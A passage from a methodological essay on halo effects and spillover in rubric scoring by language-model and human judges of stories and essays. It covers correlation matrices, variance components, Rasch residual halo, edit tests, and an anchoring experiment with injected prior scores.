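When c is 0.8, different judges' scores in the halo case correlate at 0.81 on the same dimension and 0.60 on different dimensions. Each judge's own scores still correlate at 0.72 across dimensions. The judges now meet the first three criteria, and their results are much closer to those for real dependence, which were 0.80 and 0.72. A researcher who assumed that the judges' impressions were independent would estimate the true correlation at 0.60/0.81, or 0.74, when it is 0.40. They would also estimate that the judge's impression accounts for 12 per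 cent of the variance, when it accounts for 58 per cent.

Campbell and Fiske pointed out that when two methods overlap, all the correlations between them rise together. The gap between the same-dimension and different-dimension correlations stays the same, and in the halo case it is 0.21 whether or not the judges share an impression. That gap is a²(1 − ρ), the part of a score that is specific to its dimension and that both judges detect, so it is still evidence that the judges distinguish the dimensions to some extent. The matrix can't show how much of the remaining agreement comes from the stories.

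### How alike model judges are

The evidence suggests that using models from different developers helps only a little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common label.

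The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. To express this as a number of independent judges, Kohli divided the number of judges, k, by a term that grows with the average correlation between their errors, φ:

effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. Pairs of judges from the same model family had an error correlation of about 0.44, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Kohli estimated that human panels would be worth about four to six independent judges.

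These were classification tasks with a single answer, and models may agree more often or less often about fiction. But Kohli found a similar error correlation, 0.44, when the models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Using better models may not make the errors more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

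How much judges agree may also depend on whether they compare texts or score them one at a time. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compares models with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In one set of pairwise comparisons, the model OLMo 2 32B agreed with other models at an average of 0.39, but with experts at only 0.11. When judges scored one reply at a time, as they usually do with stories, the figures were 0.12 and 0.06. The smaller gap is not very reassuring, because many of the models gave every reply the same score, which makes agreement zero.

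There is evidence that model judges of fiction can share a strong preference that readers lack. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 60 pairs of short stories. The two stories in each pair were written from the same premise, one by a model trained to reason at length and the other by an older or less specialised model from the same company. Seven students chose between the stories, and a panel of Llama and Qwen models scored each story on five dimensions, including empathy and engagement. The reasoning model's story had the higher average panel score in 59 of the 60 pairs but won only 55.2 per cent of the students' votes. The preference appeared in all five versions of the judge and was partly related to sentence length.

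The two percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a slight but steady preference is enough to win nearly every pair. The panel's average gap was 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The students also hardly agreed with one another (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). But if two judges both favour one model's stories on every dimension, all the correlations between them will rise, and the judges will seem to confirm each other. Subtracting each writing model's average from its stories' scores would remove most of this effect, but not a shared liking for particular stories by the same model.

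### Choosing judges who differ

Campbell and Fiske advised choosing methods that differ in where their data come from, who observes and how the scoring works. For stories, this means including human readers for at least a sample of the stories, and some measures that don't depend on a judge.

The readers should not see the model's scores. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, staff rated psychology students after seeing the students' ratings of themselves and their teammates. Staff and teammate ratings agreed more closely than those from any other pair of methods, and Campbell and Fiske list the staff's access to the teammates' ratings as one possible reason.

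A program can measure grammar by counting errors per hundred words, and completeness by checking whether the text breaks off mid-sentence. These measures are crude, but they don't depend on whether anyone liked the story.

An error count can be useful even if it is noisy. Suppose the two invented judges had scored grammar and creativity, with all the other values unchanged, and half the variance in the error count reflects true grammar. With the sign reversed so that fewer errors give a higher number, the count would have these correlations with the judge's scores:

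| | Real dependence | Halo effect |
|---|---|---|
| Error count and grammar score | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Error count and creativity score | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Creativity correlation divided by grammar correlation | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The ratio in the last row equals the true correlation between grammar and creativity, because noise in the count and in the judge's scores lowers both correlations in the ratio by the same proportion.

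This works only if the judge's impression is unrelated to the errors. If spelling mistakes lower the judge's opinion of the whole story, the error count will also predict the creativity score, and the ratio will be too high. A low ratio is therefore good evidence that the two qualities are not closely related, but a high one may only reflect the judge's reaction to the errors. The error count must also vary between stories, which could be a problem for stories as uniformly grammatical as the Hindi ones.

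Campbell and Fiske recommended including at least two traits expected to be unrelated. A rubric for fiction might add a score for, say, how much of the story is dialogue. If two judges' dialogue scores correlate with their creativity scores, but the share of text in quotation marks, as measured by a program, does not, the judges probably share an overall impression of each story that affects both scores.

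### A different judge for each dimension

A simpler design is to have a different judge score each dimension and measure how far the correlations fall. If one judge scored completeness and another scored fluency, the correlation would stay at 0.72 under real dependence. Under a halo effect, it would fall to 0.14 if the judges' impressions were unrelated, but only to 0.60 if their impressions correlated at 0.8. The halo effect is therefore at least as large as the drop, provided the judges are equally reliable.

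In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) tried this with 2,000 expository essays by seventh-grade students in the United States. Four groups of trained raters each scored one trait: development of ideas, organisation, voice or conventions (such as spelling and grammar). A fifth group scored all four. Two raters from each group read each essay, and Lai and colleagues added the two raters' scores. The averages below are calculated from their matrix.

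| Scores compared | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Different traits, same raters | 0.67 | 0.55–0.75 |
| Different traits, a separate group for each | 0.54 | 0.42–0.63 |
| Same trait, single-trait group and all-trait group | 0.64 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Different traits, single-trait group and all-trait group | 0.52 | 0.39–0.58 |

Using separate raters lowered the average correlation by 0.13. Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random, but the groups had similar rates of agreement, so differences in the raters' skill are unlikely to account for the whole drop.

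Noise limits how strongly two scores can correlate if their errors are independent, so correlations above that limit suggest shared errors. Lai and colleagues report the agreement, r, between two raters from the same group, and the standard formula 2r/(1 + r) converts this into the reliability of their combined score. When one pair of raters scored all four traits, four of the six correlations were above the limit for independent errors. For example, organisation and voice correlated at 0.75, against a limit of 0.60. When separate raters scored the traits, all six correlations were below their limits. We would expect this pattern if a rater's view of an essay affected several scores at once.

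The raters who scored everything showed a halo effect, but much of the correlation was also real, or at least common to all the raters. After correcting the separate raters' scores for noise, Lai and colleagues still estimated correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 among development, organisation and voice. Only conventions seemed worth scoring separately, and even those scores had an estimated correlation of 0.85 with the other three combined.

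It is less clear whether the separate raters shared an impression. Using the more ambitious model described by Marsh and colleagues, Lai and colleagues found a general factor in the separate raters' scores that correlated at 0.91 with the one in the all-trait raters' scores, which puzzled them. Raters who score only organisation may still be swayed by an essay's general polish, and Eckes and Jin mention the possibility that the same features influence all raters alike. But the factor could equally be general writing ability. The model's estimate of −0.11 for the correlation between development and conventions supports this reading. It is hard to believe that students who develop their ideas well have slightly worse spelling and grammar, so the general factors had probably absorbed some real dependence.

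Human readers have little time, so it may be practical to have each of them score only one dimension. With model judges, it usually makes more sense to have every judge score every dimension. If one model always scores grammar and another always scores creativity, a low correlation between the two scores may only mean that one of the models is a poor judge.

### Dividing the variance

When every judge scores every story on every dimension, a researcher can also divide the variation in the scores by source. The resulting variance components contain the same information as the correlation matrix. In the two-case model, each component is one of the matrix's correlations or the difference between two of them.

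| Component | How to calculate it from the matrix | Real dependence | Halo, unrelated impressions | Halo, impressions correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Different dimensions, different judges | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Story by dimension | Same dimension minus different dimensions, both across judges | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Judge by story | Different dimensions, same judge minus different judges | 0 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
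| Remainder | What is left | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The story component is how much higher or lower a story scores than others across all judges and dimensions. The story-by-dimension component is the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that the judges agree a story has, such as better grammar than creativity. If the story-by-dimension component is close to zero, the judges agree on almost nothing in the sub-scores beyond an overall score.

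The judge-by-story component is large when one judge likes a particular story more than the other judges do and scores it higher across the rubric. Lai and colleagues list a large component among the usual symptoms of a halo effect, but it can also come from legitimate differences in reading. The component includes only the part of a judge's impression that the other judges don't share, which is why it is so small in the last column.

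Two other components affect the averages. The judge component is the difference in overall severity between judges. The judge-by-dimension component is how that difference varies across dimensions, as when one judge is unusually hard on grammar and easy on creativity. Neither changes the correlations among one judge's scores, because each shifts all the stories' scores on a given dimension by the same amount. But when different judges score different stories, as in HANNA, differences in leniency raise the correlations.

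### Rasch measurement and residual halo

Many-facet Rasch measurement is a model that educational researchers use to separate severity and difficulty from the quality of the work. It can handle data in which each judge has scored only some of the stories, provided that enough stories have scores from more than one judge to connect them all. For a rubric with whole-number scores, the model is:

ln(P_k / P_k−1) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

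P_k is the probability that a story gets the score k, and P_k−1 is the probability that it gets k − 1. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of getting k rather than k − 1. On the right, θ is the quality of the story, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the dimension, and τ_k the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k.

Suppose a story has a quality of 2.0, the judge a severity of 0.5, the dimension a difficulty of 0.3, and the step from 7 to 8 a difficulty of 0.2. Subtracting the last three from the quality gives 1.0, so the odds of an 8 over a 7 are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. If the judge's severity is 1.5 instead, the result is 0 and the odds are even.

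Residual halo is the correlation left over after this model has done its work. To calculate it, a researcher:

1. fits the model to the scores of all the judges together, which gives an expected score for each judge, story and dimension
2. subtracts each expected score from the actual one and divides by the spread that the model predicts
3. takes one judge's residuals (the results of step 2), correlates them across stories for every pair of dimensions, and averages the correlations.

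If the model predicts that a judge will give a story 7.2 for grammar and 6.8 for creativity, and the judge gives 8 for both, both residuals are positive. If the judge's residuals usually rise and fall together, the judge has a high residual halo.

The name is somewhat misleading, because the model has only one quality, θ, for each story. If grammatical stories are also fluent to a degree that θ does not explain, the residuals for grammar and fluency will correlate even for a perfect judge. But an impression that all the judges share becomes part of θ and disappears from the residuals.

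Eckes and Jin looked for individual halo raters with a newer model that uses difficulty instead, separating raters who find some criteria harder than others from those who treat them all as equally hard. They applied it to two sets of German exam essays and identified three of the 12 raters in one set as possible halo raters, although the model fitted no better than the ordinary Rasch model. It would probably miss some kinds of halo effect in a story judge. GPT-4o scored the Hindi stories much higher for grammar than for context awareness, so it did not treat the two as equally hard, but a general impression could still have moved both scores up and down together from story to story.

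### An audit of twelve model judges

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the preregistered audit from August 2026, applies these methods to student essays. Its author, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, had 12 models from four providers score 977 Portuguese essays, written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on the exam's five criteria. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays; the twelfth model's provider withdrew access partway through the study. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times. The scoring and extra checks took about 110,000 requests and cost about $460.

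The judges differed widely in severity. On the Portuguese essays, which are scored out of 1,000, the most lenient judge's average total was 219 points higher than the most severe judge's. The correlations with the human totals did not show this difference, since they were similar for all 12 judges, between 0.47 and 0.56.

Sunkavalli divided the variance in the Portuguese total scores as follows.

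| Component | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Judge (severity) | 16.7% |
| Judge by essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 7.8% |
| Essay prompt | 3.5% |
| Judge by prompt | 1.0% |

The 14.3 per cent for the judge-by-essay interaction is consistent with a halo effect but doesn't establish one. Because the analysis used total scores, a judge who added ten points on each criterion would look the same as one who added fifty on a single criterion.

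Even among judges that agreed with people about equally well, some were much more likely than others to raise or lower all five scores together. Before any adjustment, the average correlation between a judge's scores for different criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. The correlation that remained after adjustment, called residual halo, averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

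Sunkavalli first compared the model judges' halo with that of trained people, using two sets of English essays that human raters had scored on separate traits. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, with an average of 0.148. The model judges' average was 0.116 higher. The preregistered margin was 0.10, so the result narrowly supported the hypothesis that models show more halo than people.

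That comparison was between models scoring Portuguese essays on five criteria and people scoring English essays on different traits. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the people, and got the opposite result after fitting one Rasch model to all the scores, human and model, for each set of essays.

| Residual halo | Model judges | Median model | Two human raters |
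|---|---|---|---|
| First essay set | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second essay set (long narratives) | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli still regards the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not originally planned. It followed a reviewer's criticism of the first, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that it might not have been run if the first result had gone the other way. A preregistered study that uses the same essays and traits for everyone would be more convincing.

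The other reason is that the human raters' residual halo changed so much even though their scores stayed the same. It was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the Rasch model included only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the language models. Each fit is a separate calibration, with its own estimate of every essay's quality, and Sunkavalli concludes that halo figures from different calibrations can't be compared.

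A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each score is the sum of the essay's quality, the rater's personal view of the whole essay, and noise. Personal views and noise have equal variance, and different raters' views are unrelated. We estimate quality by averaging all of the essay's scores, rather than fitting a Rasch model, and subtract that average from each score. With two raters and four traits, each rater's scores make up half of the average, so subtracting it removes much of the halo effect, and a rater's residuals on different traits correlate at 0.27. With 13 raters, they correlate at 0.47.

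Now suppose that 11 of the 13 judges are language models whose personal views correlate at 0.8, and the other two are people with independent views. The average mostly reflects what the models have in common, so subtracting it removes most of the models' halo effect and leaves the people's in place. The residual halo is 0.16 for each model and 0.59 for each person, even though personal views affect every judge's scores equally.

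These values are invented, and Sunkavalli did not test this explanation. But the pattern resembles the audit's second comparison, so impressions shared among the models could have produced the reversal. A fairer test would include as many people as models, or estimate each essay's quality from a separate group of judges whose halo is not being compared.

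## Changing one property of a story at a time

An edit test can often reveal an impression that all the judges share, which comparing judges can't do. The researcher changes one property of a story, such as its spelling, and has the same judge score both versions. If only the grammar score falls, the judge has scored grammar separately from the other dimensions. If the creativity score falls too, although the plot is the same, that drop is spillover. Nisbett and Wilson used the same logic when they filmed one instructor in a warm and a cold interview.

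An edit test gives the most direct evidence of whether a score tracks the property it is named for, and it needs only one judge. It also works when scores hardly vary. Most of Patil and colleagues' Hindi stories have a grammar score of 9, but a researcher could add errors to them to see how bad grammar affects GPT-4o's scores.

### How to run the test

The first step is to choose sound stories, because a story with a muddled plot and poor grammar leaves the scores little room to fall. Before any scoring, the researcher then writes down which dimensions each edit should move. For a small rubric, the predictions might look like this:

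| Edit | Grammar | Completeness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add spelling errors | Falls | No change | No change |
| Cut the last paragraph | No change | Falls | May fall |
| Replace the plot with a stock one | No change | No change | Falls |

Cutting the last paragraph may remove a clever twist, so this edit can't test for spillover into the creativity score. Unless predictions are written down beforehand, almost any result would be easy to explain away.

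The edits should be made at several strengths, so that a researcher can see whether the target score falls steadily and at what strength the other scores begin to fall with it. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of model judges in several languages, has a strength setting that determines what share of the final sentences a program removes, or how likely each sentence is to change places.

People then need to confirm that each edit changed its target and nothing else. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three annotators compare original and edited scientific claims without knowing which was which. Of 190 edits meant to be harmless, only 96 passed the check. All but two of the failures came from edits that added words. The editing model had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a new claim. In other cases,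 the annotators disagreed about whether a more precise name for something changed the claim.

A program can do part of this checking. *OpenMEVA* (2021), a test of automatic measures for stories, used a grammar classifier to remove stories that editing had accidentally made ungrammatical. This matters for plot edits because a lower grammar score is not spillover if the edit damaged the grammar.

If a language model makes the edits, a different model should judge them. Chen and colleagues used three model families to make, check and judge their edits. Rewriting a story around a stock plot also changes its wording throughout, so the fairest comparison is with a version that the same model has reworded without changing the plot.

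The judge should score each version in a separate request, in random order and with no sign of which version is the original. A human judge should see only one version of each story. The results go into a table with a row for each edit and a column for each dimension. Each cell gives the average drop in score and its 95 per cent interval. The interval should reflect the variation between stories, because scoring one story ten times reduces the noise in its score but doesn't measure how the edit would affect other stories.

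### Eighteen edits to a thousand texts

The founding study of this kind is *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* by Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) (NLG is natural language generation). They noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities of news summaries correlated more strongly with one another than human experts' scores did. To find out whether the model was confusing the qualities, they first read about 300 papers and wrote clear definitions of 11 qualities, which they arranged in a tree. Fluency includes grammaticality, so an edit that damages the grammar should lower both scores, but it should not change the score for coherence, which does not include grammaticality.

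Hu and colleagues edited each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways. Simple rules produced four types of edit, such as spelling mistakes, and GPT-4 produced the others from hand-written examples. The texts were 400 summaries of news articles or conversations, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data from tables, so none were stories. The judges wrote a short analysis before giving each score from 1 to 5. The originals scored close to 5 on every aspect, so the largest possible drop was about 4 points. The table below gives some of the average drops for GPT-3.5.

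| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Spelling mistakes lowered the grammaticality score by 3.65 points, as they should, but they also lowered coherence by 1.16 points and informativeness (how much of the required information a text contains) by 0.61. GPT-3.5 did separate these aspects to some extent, since coherence fell only about a third as far as grammaticality.

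Edits that introduced conflicting facts caused much more spillover, lowering all 11 scores by at least 2.5 points. In one example, a summary of a conversation about tablets reverses the advice, making Apple the best brand and Samsung the one to avoid. The drop in informativeness is defensible, because a summary with the wrong facts conveys less of its source. But the sentences are still grammatical, so there is no good reason for the 2.78-point drop in grammaticality that these edits caused.

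Other faults had little effect on the scores for other qualities. When GPT-4 added a sentence of unsupported detail, the score for avoiding unsupported content fell by 1.01 points and no other score fell by more than 0.23. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if one striking feature affected all the scores, except that GPT-3.5 seems to have reacted to two such features, bad grammar and factual conflict. Overlapping definitions probably don't explain why scores fell together, because they still did when Hu and colleagues left the criterion in the prompt empty.

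The third row of the table shows that low spillover can be misleading. Putting sentences in the wrong order should lower coherence, and the annotators agreed that it should, but GPT-3.5's coherence score barely fell. Its other scores didn't fall much either, but only because it had not detected the change.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the others unchanged. Bad grammar and factual conflicts were especially likely to make it lower unrelated scores. A more capable judge doesn't necessarily separate the dimensions better, because the more faults it detects, the more chances there are for one to affect the wrong score.

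The study has some weaknesses as a guide to judging fiction. Given detailed definitions, its 40 annotators' judgments matched the expected effects in 94.4 per cent of cases, but they checked edits to only four of the 1,000 texts. This supports the choice of edits but doesn't show that GPT-4 made each one cleanly. Hu and colleagues also left out interestingness, one of the qualities that matter most in a story, because it is so subjective. The GPT models date from November 2023, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current judges.

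### Judges that miss the change

A judge who gives every story a 7 shows no spillover, so Chen and colleagues measure both invariance, the share of irrelevant edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of relevant edits that change it. They prove that neither measure limits the other. Averaging the two would be misleading, because a judge who never changes a verdict and one who changes it after every edit would both score 0.5.

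Chen and colleagues asked judges to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. A relevant edit might change the claim that a method may help in one river basin to the claim that it helps in all of them. They converted the judges' graded scores into verdicts, using a cut-off for each judge that kept invariance at 0.90 or above. The seven models then had an average invariance of 0.945 and an average sensitivity of 0.319. Even the most sensitive, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44 per cent of the relevant changes. The models were mostly small and inexpensive. They applied a single criterion, so the study doesn't measure spillover between dimensions, but it does show that a judge can reliably ignore irrelevant edits and still fail to measure the intended quality.

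Weak judges can also change their verdicts in the wrong direction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model wrote pairs of chatbot responses, one to satisfy a rubric item and one to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as intended in 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs and the wrong way in 17.8 per cent. Some of the intended changes were therefore probably luck, and the number of wrong-way changes gives a rough idea of how many.

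Bhat and Varma (2026), in *What makes the whole?*, tested four models as judges of summaries, dialogue and essays. A formula based on the dimension scores reconstructed the judges' overall scores with an R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.755 and 0.934. This is much higher than most of the figures Feuer and colleagues found when they predicted overall verdicts from separate criteria.

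A judge who wrote the same number in every field would have an R² of 1, so a high R² does not show that a judge considers each quality and then combines them. Bhat and Varma damaged one trait of a text at a time and found that a high R² did not imply that the judge responded to the damage. The judges also ranked the importance of the traits very differently from people, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.20.

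The structure of the rubric explained 38.4 per cent of the variation in how judges combined the scores, compared with 2.2 per cent for the choice of model. This suggests that a researcher with unsatisfactory sub-scores should look at the rubric before trying another judge. However, these figures do not measure how accurate the scores are.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied the internal activity of 25 small language models that gave student writing a single overall score. Another model damaged 26 responses on one rubric dimension at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary, and two trained raters checked the damaged versions. Huang and colleagues then compared a scoring model's activity on the clean and damaged versions to calculate a direction in that activity for each dimension.

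In the longer writing tasks, the directions for different dimensions were partly separate. Huang and colleagues then pushed the models' activity along one direction at a time. For a response with damaged grammar, pushing along the grammar direction moved the score only about 2 per cent more than pushing along another dimension's direction. A model can therefore contain separate information about two qualities without using it separately in its score. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the finding may not hold for the models that researchers normally use as judges.

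### Spelling errors and human judges

Human judges show spillover too. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) asked 51 trainee teachers to mark four English essays by secondary-school students, two strong and two weak. Each essay had two versions, with either one or seven spelling and punctuation errors per 100 words. The teachers gave each essay an overall mark and marks on seven scales.

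Six of those scales should not have depended on spelling, but the errors lowered the marks on five of them, including support of arguments and the internal organisation of paragraphs. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.63 standard deviations. The exception was the scale for the introduction and conclusion. Jansen and colleagues suggest that teachers could judge this more easily without distraction because they only had to look at two parts of the essay. If so, dimensions about one part of a story, such as its ending, may suffer less spillover than those about the whole story.

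The errors lowered the scores of strong essays about as much as those of weak ones. A second experiment with 66 trainee teachers also found spillover, and a warning about spelling reduced it on three of the six scales.

Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, describe a more extreme example from Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), who prepared two texts. One had good grammar and spelling but didn't cover the required content, and the other covered the content but was full of errors. Raters gave the first text high marks for content and the second low marks, even when they had a rubric.

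Trüb and colleagues point out that most such experiments use only a few texts, so the results may not apply to others. They had 200 trainee teachers mark unedited stories by sixth-grade learners of English and compared the marks with experts' ratings. Spelling and vocabulary had the most influence on the marks for other qualities. The stories were more representative than a few edited essays, but without edits it is harder to tell what caused a low mark. An experiment with model judges can avoid much of this trade-off, because editing and scoring hundreds of stories takes little effort.

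### Edits designed for stories

Researchers have already developed edits for stories, although mostly to test automatic measures rather than rubric scores. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DeltaScore*, used nine types, including these:

| Quality | Edit |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Swap neighbouring letters, so that "what" becomes "whta" |
| Coherence | Shuffle the sentences |
| Relatedness to the title | Remove words connected with the title |
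| Logic | Send a character fishing on the moon instead of at a lake |
| Interest | Replace a tense meeting with an estranged father by a calm talk |

Xie and colleagues used a language model to measure how much each edit lowered a story's probability. They expected typos to lower the probability of a fluent story more than that of a clumsy one, so the size of the drop would indicate how fluent the story had been. But the edits aimed at a quality did not consistently predict human scores for that quality better than other edits did. Shuffling all the words in a story, a very crude edit, predicted human scores well for several qualities.

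The edits may have missed their targets, or the human scores may have been partly responsible. If readers' scores for fluency and coherence are correlated, any measure that predicts one will tend to predict the other. Because Xie and colleagues measured probabilities, their results don't show how a rubric judge would react to the same edits. The edits would still be a good starting point for such a test if people check them first.

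### Crossing spelling errors with a stock plot

A researcher can learn more by combining two edits than by testing each alone. Suppose we have 40 stories with unusual plots, such as one about a girl who trains the mice in her attic to run a post office. We rewrite each story with a stock plot, so that this girl, for example, loses her kitten and finds it again. We then copy both versions and add spelling errors to the copies, which gives four versions of every story in what is called a 2 by 2 design. The average scores below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 10.

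| Version | Grammar | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual plot, correct spelling | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Unusual plot, spelling errors | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Stock plot, correct spelling | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Stock plot, spelling errors | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Each effect is the average of two differences. For example, the errors lower the creativity score by 0.9 with the unusual plot and by 0.3 with the stock plot, so the average spillover is 0.6.

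| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target effect: spelling errors on grammar | (3.0 + 3.0) / 2 | 3.0 |
| Target effect: stock plot on creativity | (2.5 + 1.9) / 2 | 2.2 |
| Spillover: spelling errors on creativity | (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 | 0.6 |
| Spillover: stock plot on grammar | (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 | 0.2 |
| Interaction on creativity | 0.9 − 0.3 | 0.6 |

Both target effects are large, so this judge detects the edits, and both are several times larger than the spillover. The interaction shows whether the errors lower creativity scores more for one plot than for the other. It would be zero if the judge took a fixed amount off every score for bad spelling. Here the errors lower creativity scores more for the unusual plot. They may hide some of its inventive details, or stories with a stock plot may already have such low creativity scores that the judge tends not to lower them further.

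These averages are uncertain. If the spillover into creativity has a standard deviation of 1.2 across the 40 stories, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its average runs from about 0.2 to 1.0. If the noise in the four scores is equal and independent, the interaction has twice the spillover's standard deviation, so its interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.4 and includes zero. We would need 160 stories to estimate the interaction as precisely as the spillover.

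The results can also help to explain the correlation between scores in ordinary stories. Each point that an edit takes off grammar costs 0.6/3.0, or 0.20, of a point of creativity, and each point off creativity costs 0.2/2.2, or 0.09, of a point of grammar. Suppose that the two true qualities are unrelated and vary equally, and that there is no noise. Calling these two rates k₁ and k₂, the scores would then correlate at:

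r = (k₁ + k₂) / √[(1 + k₁²)(1 + k₂²)] = 0.28

If this judge's scores for ordinary stories correlate at 0.7, spillover of this size probably doesn't explain all of the correlation. The rest could come from real dependence, or from an impression based on something the edits didn't change. The calculation is rough because it assumes spelling errors have the same effect as every other kind of bad grammar.

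### When errors do spoil the story

The main objection to the edit test is that some spillover may be legitimate, because errors can make a plot harder to follow or enjoy. This depends partly on how the dimension is defined. Misspellings don't make a story about mice who run a post office less creative if creativity means how unusual the events are, but they can if it means how much the reader enjoys the invention. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that judges may never be able to separate criteria completely, but point out that the distinction matters for feedback. Telling a student that an essay is poorly argued doesn't help when the problem is its spelling. Nor does it help a researcher to work on a model's plots when spelling errors have lowered the plot scores.

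A researcher can also check whether the errors made the story hard to follow. *Fabula Entropy Indexing* (2021) measures a story's coherence by how much readers disagree when they answer questions about it. One group of readers could answer questions about the correct version and another about the misspelt one. If both groups can explain why the mice opened a post office and how the story ends, the errors have not hidden the plot. Questions like these are a better control than human scores, because the teachers in the spelling experiments showed spillover themselves.

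It also helps to test the same kind of edit at several strengths. If the creativity score falls only when there are so many errors that readers can't follow the story, the drop is probably legitimate. If it falls after two or three typos on a page, lost comprehension is an unlikely cause.

The objection is much weaker when a change to the plot lowers the grammar score. A stock plot can't make a correct sentence ungrammatical, so if people have confirmed that the grammar is equally good in both versions, the lower score must come from the judge.

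Finally, a researcher can improve stories instead of damaging them. Suppose a story has a few errors but is easy to follow, and someone corrects the errors. If the creativity score rises, it can't be because the plot became understandable, since it already was. The stories should be of middling quality so that their scores have room to rise.

Edits that damage a text and edits that improve it can give quite different results. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, edited a model's answers to 105 health questions. Each question had two rubrics, one written by experts and one by a language model. Edits that made an answer fail every item on one rubric usually lowered its score on the other substantially, but edits that made it pass every item hardly raised the other score. Some transfer between the rubrics was desirable here, because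 both were supposed to measure the quality of the same answer. But if damaging edits to stories also change other scores more than improving edits do, a test that uses only damaging edits may exaggerate how closely the scores move together.

Even a careful edit test can only find spillover from the properties the researcher changes. If a judge likes stories about animals and scores them higher on every dimension, adding spelling errors won't reveal this. The researcher can instead edit properties outside the rubric, such as subject or length. Another option is to show the judge a different prior score or label, which changes the judge's impression without changing the story.

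## Changing how the judge is asked

A researcher can also keep the stories fixed and vary whether the judge scores the dimensions together, in what order, with which definitions and with what other information. The actual relationship between completeness and fluency in those stories doesn't change with the procedure. If the two scores correlate at 0.72 under one procedure and at 0.50 under another, the change of procedure must have caused the difference.

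Some of that difference may come from noise instead of a halo effect, so the researcher needs to run each procedure at least twice to find out how noisy its scores are.

### Giving the judge an impression

A few extra lines in the request can change how a language model judges a text, much as Nisbett and Wilson changed students' opinions of an instructor by filming him twice. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts, five of them creative writing, from 0 to 5. In one condition, the models received only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, they were also told that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score an earlier attempt had received. That score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

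The average score fell for all eight models, and for seven of them the fall was too consistent across texts to be put down to chance. Scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. The average fall was 0.28 points for creative writing and 0.05 for code review. Each text was identical in both conditions, so the extra lines must have lowered the scores.

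Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at a few combinations of model and task. Adding the lines about the earlier score changed the judge's scores markedly, but changing the number within the failing range made little further difference. The effect looks more like a general impression that the text had already failed than a pull towards a particular number. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the lines reduced the effect, although this was tested on only one combination of model and task.

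This is the most direct halo test, because it changes the judge's impression without changing the text. But the earlier score was always low, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would raise scores. The extra lines also included the attempt number, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the earlier score. Each text got a single overall score, so we don't know whether the impression would have moved grammar and creativity scores together.

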